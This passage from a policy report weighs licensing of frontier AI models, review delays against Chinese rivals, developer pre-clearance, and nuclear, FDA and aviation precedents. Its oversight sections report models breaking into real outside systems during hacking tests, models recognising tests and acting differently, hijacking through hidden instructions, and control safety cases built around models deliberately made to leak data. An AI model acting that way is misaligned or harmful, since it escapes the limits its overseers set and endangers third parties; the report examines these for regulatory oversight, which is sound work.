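*Certified Safe* would therefore require permission before training begins and set separate conditions for internal use. Lorica discusses two narrower ideas. The first would make companies evaluate an internal model before using it to develop a successor. Lorica finds this more practical than a ban on self-improvement, but doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. The second would require three to nine months of public deployment before a company could use a model for internal research. Lorica is less convinced by this, because public use may not reveal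 the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools and training systems.

The public-deployment rule would also add to the delay from licensing. After a 14-month review, a developer could not use a model in its own research until 17 to 23 months after applying. Even with a 30-day review, the wait would be four to ten months. That is longer than the current interval between releases, so developers would have to build each new model without help from the one before it.

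## What waiting for approval costs a developer against its rivals

Suppose a company finishes a model in March and gets approval in May. The approval is still worth having, because the company has nothing better on sale. But if a competitor launched an equally good model in April without needing permission, some customers will already have bought that one. Altman objected to this kind of loss in 2025. Overlapping reviews don't prevent it, because each model still reaches customers late.

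How much ground a developer loses depends on how long its rivals wait. If it is L months ahead of a rival, and reviews delay it by D months and the rival by d months, its lead in the market becomes

L − (D − d)

A 14-month review would not change the leader's lead if its rival faced the same wait, but a one-month review of the leader alone would shorten that lead by a month.

### When every developer waits

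If all developers waited equally long, they would lose some revenue by selling each model later, but none would lose customers to another because of the review. In practice, review times would vary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release a leading model about every 26 days, so each faces a new one from the other two about every 39 days. A developer whose review ran six weeks longer than its rivals' would probably see one of them launch first. A regulator that took two months over every model could therefore do less competitive damage than one that took anywhere from two weeks to two months.

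### How far behind Chinese developers are

The argument is stronger when some rivals don't wait at all, and Chinese companies are the usual example. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI adapted a method from exam scoring called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

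p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which gave each model a single ability score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro on par with US models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public.

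Later Chinese models were closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July.

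| Source | Chinese model | Ability compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 | Overall | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the test used. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index, and it doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. The estimate in the table uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that does account for difficulty. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

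Some widely reported figures for the gap between US and Chinese AI are percentages, which don't convert into months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent by October. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the top US model scored 1,503 in March and the top Chinese one 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The outlet called this a lead of "less than three percentage points", apparently after dividing the 39-point difference by the total score. That percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the US model about 56 percent of the time.

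The estimates in the table all measure how long ago US developers had what Chinese developers have now. A developer waiting for approval cares more about how soon a rival will match the model it is waiting to sell. scaling01 extended recent trends and estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its limited release in April. The range for the two companies was 6.6 to 12.5 months. Moonshot's trend reaches that level in late December 2026, so this forecast can soon be checked.

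The latest estimates differ on whether Chinese models are catching up or falling further behind. A Mozilla report put Chinese downloadable models four months behind in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

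### How much of the lead a review would use up

The table divides several delays by leads of four, six and eight months, assuming that the rival doesn't wait.

| Delay | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6's limited release) | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| 30 days (Executive Order 14409) | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| 90 days (reported May draft) | 74% | 49% | 37% |
| 14 months (NRC review of Clinch River) | 350% | 233% | 175% |

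A 30-day review would leave most of the developer's lead intact. With a 14-month review, the rival would match the model six to ten months before the developer could sell it. These figures apply to the leading US developer. A company further back may have no lead to lose. For example, scaling01 found Google already behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in July.

The effect on a developer's lead also depends on whether delays accumulate. If every model comes out 30 days late but the developer keeps working at the same speed, its lead shrinks by 30 days only once. If each review also delayed the start of the next model by 30 days, a developer on a 77-day cycle would lose a four-month lead in about ten months. A one-time loss seems more likely as long as developers can use unreleased models in their own research. Delays would be more likely to accumulate if a rule restricted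 internal use or if a company lost revenue it needed for chips.

### Models that anyone can download

Models with downloadable weights are a harder problem, because a customer can run one on its own computers without buying anything from the developer. The White House's framework reportedly leaves them out. Epoch AI found that the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in ability was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a model four months behind can still be noticeably weaker.

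Downloadable models already compete inside the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers are building products on downloadable Chinese models. These models can also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. Customers content with slightly older abilities may prefer the cheaper model whether or not the government reviews the newest one. A developer whose release is delayed therefore mainly loses customers who would pay more for the best model.

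In hacking, the skill that the 2026 reviews focused on, US developers may have more time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models. On 41 known browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so about 20 times. The testers used only a few benchmarks, though, and Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, reached step 11 on average.

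### What limits the rivals' pace

Chinese developers have far less computing power than the leading US companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. With fewer chips, a company can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, says China is very far behind in making chips and plans to follow US developers quickly while it catches up.

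A chip shortage in China does less to limit use of the country's downloadable models, because customers elsewhere can supply the computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with some of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Chinese developers also depend partly on US models. They can train their own models on the answers of stronger US ones, a technique called distillation, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on it among the threats to their progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down. Delaying the release of a US model also delays the chance to distill it. If a 30-day review slowed a Chinese rival by ten days, the US developer would lose 20 days of its lead instead of 30. mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar argument about downloadable models in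 general. It is plausible that a review would slow Chinese rivals too, but any estimate of how much is a guess, because nobody knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese models.

### What the 2026 holds cost

Within two days of Anthropic shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They came from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, which competes with Anthropic. They wrote that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders" and put American leadership in AI at risk. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers had similar tools, and now had less time to do so.

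OpenAI's objection to the limited release of GPT-5.6 was similar. The company didn't mention falling behind competitors in its statement, which is quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*.

Neither company appears to have published figures for lost use or revenue, so the commercial damage is unknown, but it was probably limited. Anthropic's customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which was only two weeks old when Fable 5 launched. OpenAI and Anthropic faced restrictions at nearly the same time, and Google launched no new leading model while those restrictions were in place.

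Chinese developers did release models around then. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after Anthropic's shutdown, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6 became generally available. Both companies must have started work long before the holds, so the timing looks coincidental. scaling01 suggests that Chinese models seemed to catch up because US companies were holding back their best models over legal uncertainty. That could explain why Kimi K3 ranked so high when it appeared. But it can't explain the gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because scaling01 measured that gap against US models released before the first hold.

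Concern about competition had already influenced the rules. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over worries that the order could hurt American competitiveness. The version Trump signed cut the review window from 90 days to 30. The law firm doesn't name China as the reason, and company lobbying and disputes within the administration may have mattered as much. China was probably part of the competitiveness concern, but public evidence doesn't show that it caused the cut.

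### Smaller developers

A license with a fixed cost is harder on a small company than a large one. If each application cost $7 million, about what the NRC's review of Clinch River would cost at its standard rate, a developer filing five a year would spend $35 million. That would be a third of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million, but only 0.35 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

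Waiting would probably hurt a new company more than the fees would. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell would spend $70 million during a 14-month review, while an established rival could keep selling its last approved model. With a 30-day review, the start-up would spend about $5 million. A law could exempt small developers or charge them less, as Congress did for developers of advanced reactors.

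Established companies also have an advantage when the rules are unclear, because they can afford to keep staff in Washington. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up "competing for political favors" when they should be trying to please customers.

The unpublished White House framework has made this complaint more concrete. Stan cites Semafor's reporting that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August preview. The unequal access is well documented, but no one has shown that a smaller company lost a sale or delayed a launch because of it. Developers of downloadable models may have lost little so far, because the framework reportedly doesn't cover them. A small company with a closed model near the frontier has more reason to object, because it may have to prepare for a review without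 knowing the criteria.

### Ways to reduce the handicap, and reasons to accept it

Congress could require a license for every model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based. DeepSeek and OpenAI would then face the same wait for American customers, so the review would not favor either company there. US developers would still be at a disadvantage abroad if the license also covered their foreign sales. Congress could exempt those sales, but a dangerous model could then be in use overseas while it awaited approval in the United States. The government could stop cloud companies from offering unlicensed downloadable models, but it would struggle to stop a business from running a copy on its own machines.

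Approval might also help a developer win customers. A bank choosing a model to handle its email might pay more for one that a government had tested against hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a message take control of the model. CAISI already runs such tests and found that publicly known attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. There is no sales data on whether customers care. The Fable 5 case also suggests a risk for developers, because it is harder for customers to rely on a model that a government can withdraw overnight. UK AISI says one benefit of downloadable models is that their providers can't change or discontinue them.

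The last reply is that a serious accident could cost the industry more than the delays would. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where Germany closed eight of its own reactors within months of the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Nobody has the numbers to make this comparison for AI, but suppose a 30-day review costs a developer $100 million in profit per model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release about 14 leading models a year between them, so the reviews would cost them $1.4 billion a year. If an accident would cost the industry $50 billion, the reviews would pay for themselves if they cut the chance of one by 2.8 percentage points a year. A company that voluntarily delayed its own model would bear the whole cost of waiting but share the benefit of a safer industry with its rivals, so even a cautious company has a reason to prefer a rule that binds its competitors too.

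## Approving developers in advance instead of reviewing each model

Most of the waiting described so far happens because the regulator starts work only when a model is finished. Licensing the developer instead, an approach called developer pre-clearance, would move most of that work to before the model exists. (In Executive Order 14409, "preclearance" means government approval of new models, not of the companies that make them.)

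### What the regulator would approve

No US law sets up such a system, so this is one plausible design, and the time periods are illustrative. The regulator would start with the company's testing. It could give the testers a model with a planted fault to see whether they find it, and rerun some of their past tests. It would also check whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could steal the model's weights, and ask who can stop a release and whether that person's pay depends on sales.

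The regulator would also study the company's incident record. It would need the underlying logs, because a company may not know about all of its own incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems in three cases during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case from January. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

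An approval might last two years and cover particular kinds of model and access, such as paid use through an app but not downloadable weights. The developer's obligations for each release would then depend on what had changed.

| Event | What the developer does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Small update | Files a notice on release day | Checks a sample of updates later |
| New leading model | Files test results and a list of changes 14 days before release | Runs short tests and can object |
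| Model that crosses a danger threshold, or first release of downloadable weights | Applies for a full review | Decides before release |
| Serious incident, concealed test result or unapproved change in safety practices | Reports it at once | Investigates and can suspend the approval |

A suspension would stop new releases but leave older models on sale, except any that were dangerous. That is milder than the June directive against Anthropic's models.

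### Why releases would wait less

Even if the examination takes 14 months, as the NRC's review of Clinch River did, it never delays a release if the company applies for renewal early enough. Only the 14-day notice does, and it takes up 18 percent of a 77-day release interval. A 14-month review of each model would last five and a half intervals.

Pre-clearance would also need far fewer staff. Examining five developers every two years, at 16,500 hours each (the estimate for Clinch River), would take about 41,000 hours a year. Short tests of 24 new models, at 1,000 hours each, would add 24,000. Together, this would require about 44 full-time employees, compared with 270 for a full review of every model.

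The first examination is harder to fit in. Congress could let existing developers keep releasing models under provisional approval until the regulator had examined each developer. A new company would have no track record to rely on, so it might have to wait more than a year to sell its first model, which would add to the advantages of established firms.

### Proposals to regulate the company

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an early proposal in September 2023, in a short framework for AI legislation. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have needed a license from an independent oversight body. To get one, they would have had to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the body could have audited the companies. Most of those conditions concern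 the company's practices, but the framework, which never became law, didn't settle whether each new model would need its own license.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a fuller case for regulating large developers as businesses. (Dean Ball later advised the Trump administration and now works at OpenAI.) The paper starts with the problem of deciding which models a law should cover. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading ones at coding. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A law could instead cover models that show dangerous behavior, but then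 a company could avoid regulation by not looking for that behavior.

They also point to dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A foreign government could steal an algorithmic secret, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or two models could be dangerous only in combination.

Their main analogy is with banking. A drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it ships, so it makes sense for the FDA to approve each product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider AI closer to banking, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse a model and the developer has to keep monitoring it.

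Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They expect this trigger to need fewer updates than one based on models, and it would spare start-ups. But it could miss a small company with a capable model. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about a tenth of that amount, so its research spending was probably below the threshold. Yet CAISI put its GLM-5.2 just four months behind US models in hacking. The proposal also might not lead to pre-clearance. They take no position on what the law should require of the companies it covers, so it could be used for disclosure alone.

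The examiner could be a private body instead of a government agency. A Lawfare article proposes a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Companies could appeal the body's decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The article reports that the executive branch is considering such a body. Ball has separately proposed that governments license private organizations to certify developers. Leicht supports Ball's general vision in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, but sees limits where security concerns take AI development out of the ordinary market. Under either proposal, an examiner that depended on the companies for money or members might be reluctant to fail one.

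### What state laws already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of the documents that an examiner would want. A large frontier developer, meaning one with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the 10^26 threshold, must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and violations can cost up to $1 million each. According to *Trust but Verify*, New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

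None of this amounts to approval. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticized Anthropic for adding a "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its older safety policy and had no binding rules on internal use, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under pre-clearance, a company would need the regulator's consent before weakening the practices its approval was based on.

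State disclosure rules may not last either. Mowshowitz reports that a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic would override much of this state law.

### The FDA's software pilot

The FDA tried something close to pre-clearance for software that counts as a medical device, such as an app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Developers update such software much more often than pacemaker manufacturers change their hardware. In 2017 the agency chose nine of more than 100 applicants for a pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

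The FDA planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. A precertified company could then release lower-risk software without a review and get a shorter review for riskier products. In return, it would share data on how its software performed in use.

The FDA tested parts of this design alongside its ordinary reviews, and no company ever gained the right to skip a review. Pear's insomnia treatment, Somryst, went through both processes, and the agency cleared it under the existing rules in March 2020.

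When the pilot ended in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it could not put the system into practice unless Congress changed the law. The agency had also seen too few companies and products to judge the approach, and it couldn't make participants supply more data than the law already required. The pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether approving companies keeps patients safe, but it suggests that an AI regulator would need explicit authority from Congress, including the power to demand evidence.

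An approval can also become outdated when a company changes. Google bought Fitbit, one of the participants, in 2021, and Pear, another participant, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. An approval of either company in 2018 might have been out of date by then, so regulators should probably re-examine a developer that gets a new owner or runs into severe financial trouble.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration has trusted companies for much longer. Its Organization Designation Authorization program lets some Boeing employees check Boeing's designs against federal rules on the agency's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX investigations, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

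The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development and that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew but didn't tell them. In 2020 the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's mistaken technical assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who did FAA work said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

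Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA also can't delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

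Doubts about Boeing's safety culture remained after these changes. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that senior managers and other employees saw that culture very differently. A month earlier, a piece of the fuselage had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

The FAA's delegation requires less trust than pre-clearing AI developers would, because the FAA still certifies every type of aircraft. An approved AI developer could release many models that no outsider had fully reviewed. The late change to MCAS is the closest parallel to AI, since developers often alter a model during its final tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A pre-cleared developer would have to report every such change to the people who judge the test results, even if the change was meant to make the model safer.

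### When a sound company builds an unsafe model

Good safety practices don't guarantee a safe model. OpenAI's practices had presumably changed little between GPT-6 Astra, which it released, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved. Only tests of the new model revealed the problem, so approving the company alone would not be enough.

Supporters of pre-clearance can reply that the regulator would still run short tests on each new model. But even a narrow test can take two or three weeks, so a 14-day notice would often be too short unless the regulator got access while the developer was still testing. Short tests are also less likely to find faults that testers don't already know to look for.

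How much safety is lost by approving developers in advance depends on how many more faults a full review would find. Suppose one new model in 20 has a serious fault that its developer missed. With 24 new models a year, 1.2 would be faulty. If short tests caught 60 percent of the faults, about one faulty model would get through every two years. If a full review caught 80 percent, about one would get through every four years. Nobody has measured the real rates, and some faults might escape both kinds of review.

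Examining the company can catch problems that even long tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also notes that some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. This argument favors both examining the company and briefly testing each model, but it does not establish that two weeks of testing would be enough.

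### How well outsiders can judge a developer

Pre-clearance works only if an outside examiner can tell whether a company's practices are good enough. METR has probably come closest to doing this for AI developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the four weeks to March 16, and METR published it in May. Examining one kind of risk at four companies therefore took about three months, although all four had agreed to take part.

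A later review tested one company's reasoning in more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims to support its low estimate of the risk from misaligned models. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question and an assessment of their behavior.

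Combining evidence this way helps most when the pieces would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model half the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it about 6 percent of the time. But if they share a weakness, the chance could be as high as 50 percent. Models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possible shared weakness that the company lists among the report's limitations.

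Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside, based on examples missing from the public version.

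That review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Even with extensive private data, METR could not say with confidence whether they had.

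A regulator with this evidence might reasonably approve Anthropic for models about as capable as those it had in July. It would have little basis for approving much stronger ones, because the low risk depended mostly on what the models couldn't do. The time horizon of the best models currently doubles every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year approval. The approval would therefore need a capability limit, which a developer might reach in months at this pace. Approving developers in advance would then save less time than the earlier calculation suggests, because more releases would need a full review.

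### Building knowledge before an application

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outside evaluators a more permanent place in the company, with six METR employees receiving workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety evidence, partly because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that evidence and publish their conclusions, though it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

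OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will look for signs that models try to undermine human control during training and internal use. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Pre-clearance would need a very similar examination of testing practice.

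Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but finds that the agreements fall short of that promise.

Arrangements like these could do for AI what pre-application talks did at Clinch River. An evaluator who stayed at OpenAI for four months would probably see at least one new model go from testing to release. By the time the company applied for approval, a regulator could have records of how it had handled failed tests, late changes and internal objections, rather than only a description written for the application.

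The current agreements are voluntary, though, and a regulator could not depend on access that a company could narrow or end. It would need a legal right to all the evidence, including anything the company had redacted from published reports. It would also need to check the evaluators' work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. With repeatable tests, the regulator could rerun a sample to see whether it got the same results.

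## Standard templates for applications and safety evidence

A regulator can judge evidence faster if every developer presents it the same way. A standard template fixes the format of an application and the evidence it must contain, so reviewers know where to look and can see what is missing. It can also let the regulator settle a common question once, so that later applicants only have to show that the answer applies to them and justify anything that differs.

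Suppose a full review takes 16,500 hours, the estimate for Clinch River, and 70 percent of that work concerns questions that the next application shares. If confirming the earlier answers takes a tenth of the original effort, the next review needs about 6,100 hours. But if a design change reopens half of the shared questions, the next review needs about 11,300 hours, which halves the saving.

### How the NRC reuses its own work

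The NRC has had a manual for its reviewers, the Standard Review Plan, since 1975. For each part of a water-cooled plant, it lists what to examine, which rules apply and what evidence the staff consider acceptable. According to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2018), applicants may depart from these criteria, but they must identify every difference and explain how their approach still meets the rules. Applicants generally use the version in effect six months before the NRC accepts the application, which gives them a fixed target.

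Design certification goes further by settling the safety of a whole design by regulation, which can cover most of a review. *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (White and Ponangi, 2024) reports that, of the manual's 18 technical topics, only site characteristics are inherently tied to a location. In August 2025, the NRC extended the life of all certifications from 15 years to 40, according to a staff paper (NRC, 2026).

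When several utilities want to build the same design, the NRC can also choose one application as the reference. The NRC's *New Reactor Licensing Process Lessons Learned Review* (2013) calls this approach "one issue, one review, one position". Later applicants copy the common text and mark it "standard". The staff confirm that it matches the reference application, then examine what differs at the new site, as the NRC's *Staff Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2016) explains for the Lee plant in South Carolina. This offers less certainty than a certification. White and Ponangi point out that the reference findings are not binding by rule, so the staff remain formally responsible for evaluating each later application in full.

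### Vogtle and the AP1000 applications that followed

The AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor from Westinghouse, is a good test of these savings because several utilities applied to build it. The NRC first used Bellefonte, in Alabama, as the reference application. Vogtle replaced it after problems with Bellefonte's geological and water data. The table compares Vogtle with two later approvals, using dates from NRC records, including *Application Review Schedule for the Combined License Application for William States Lee* and *Application Review Schedule for the Combined License Application for Turkey Point*.

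| Site | Accepted | Final safety evaluation | License | Acceptance to license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | May 2008 | August 2011 | February 2012 | 3 years 8 months |
| Lee 1 and 2 | February 2008 | August 2016 | December 2016 | 8 years 10 months |
| Turkey Point 6 and 7 | September 2009 | November 2016 | April 2018 | 8 years 7 months |

The two later approvals took more than twice as long. Measured from acceptance of the application, the safety evaluation took just over three years at Vogtle and more than seven at Turkey Point. White and Ponangi report a large improvement, but they measure from the formal schedule to the final safety evaluation, which took under 38 months at Vogtle and under 13 at Turkey Point. That comparison is misleading because the NRC issued Turkey Point's schedule in October 2015, six years after accepting the application and four months after the staff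 had finished their rounds of questions.

Applicants and outside events, rather than the NRC, caused much of the extra time. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025) attributes the reviews of six to nine years largely to applicants that cut their spending as markets changed. At Lee, Duke Energy also added a reservoir to its plans, so the NRC staff held another public meeting in June 2010 to decide what the environmental review should cover. New requirements prompted by the Fukushima accident and a dispute over storing spent fuel, which remained open from 2012 to 2014, caused other delays.

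The NRC's records don't separate time spent waiting for the agency from time spent waiting for the applicant. The best available proxy for the agency's time is the period between the nearly final safety evaluation and the final one, when applicants have few questions left to answer. That period lasted about 11 months at Lee and four at Turkey Point, whose review finished later. Reuse may explain some of the difference, but two sites are too few to tell.

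There is better evidence that reuse saved work on particular questions. Duke asked to depart from the certified design in five ways, and all five requests matched ones the staff had already reviewed for the Levy plant in Florida, so the staff could apply the same findings at Lee. Participants in the early reviews also frequently told the NRC that the reference approach was a success.

The main problem was that the standard design kept changing. Finan attributes much of the time Vogtle took to delays in certifying the AP1000, and the NRC found that its staff had to repeat parts of their reviews because applicants changed their designs. The agency had also accepted some applications with so many gaps that it could not set a schedule. A template can make gaps easier to spot, but the regulator still has to reject incomplete applications.

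Too much detail in a standard can also cause trouble. The AP1000 documents specified one kind of weld where several would have been strong enough, so builders could need permission for a harmless change. Many of the changes made at Vogtle are still missing from the certified design. Westinghouse has applied to add them and renew the certification for 40 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Power Magazine reports that the revision would make Vogtle Unit 4, as built, the reference for new plants. NRC staff plan to confirm changes they have already approved without reopening them, then review each new license application within 18 months. Those applications will be a fairer test because the design will already have been built.

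### Existing templates for AI

Nuclear regulators in Britain ask for a safety case. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. Researchers have begun writing safety case templates for AI.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) gives developers a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through hacking. The developer describes how someone might use the model in an attack, chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to get its best performance. This argument stops working once a model is good at hacking. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) addresses a different situation, in which a capable model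 might try to leak a company's data. Its argument relies on monitoring and other controls, which a team tests by deliberately building models that try to leak the data.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, includes a template for reporting on individual models. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each model that could pose large-scale risks, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers the model, its risks, the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluations. The developer must also explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation invalid. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released.

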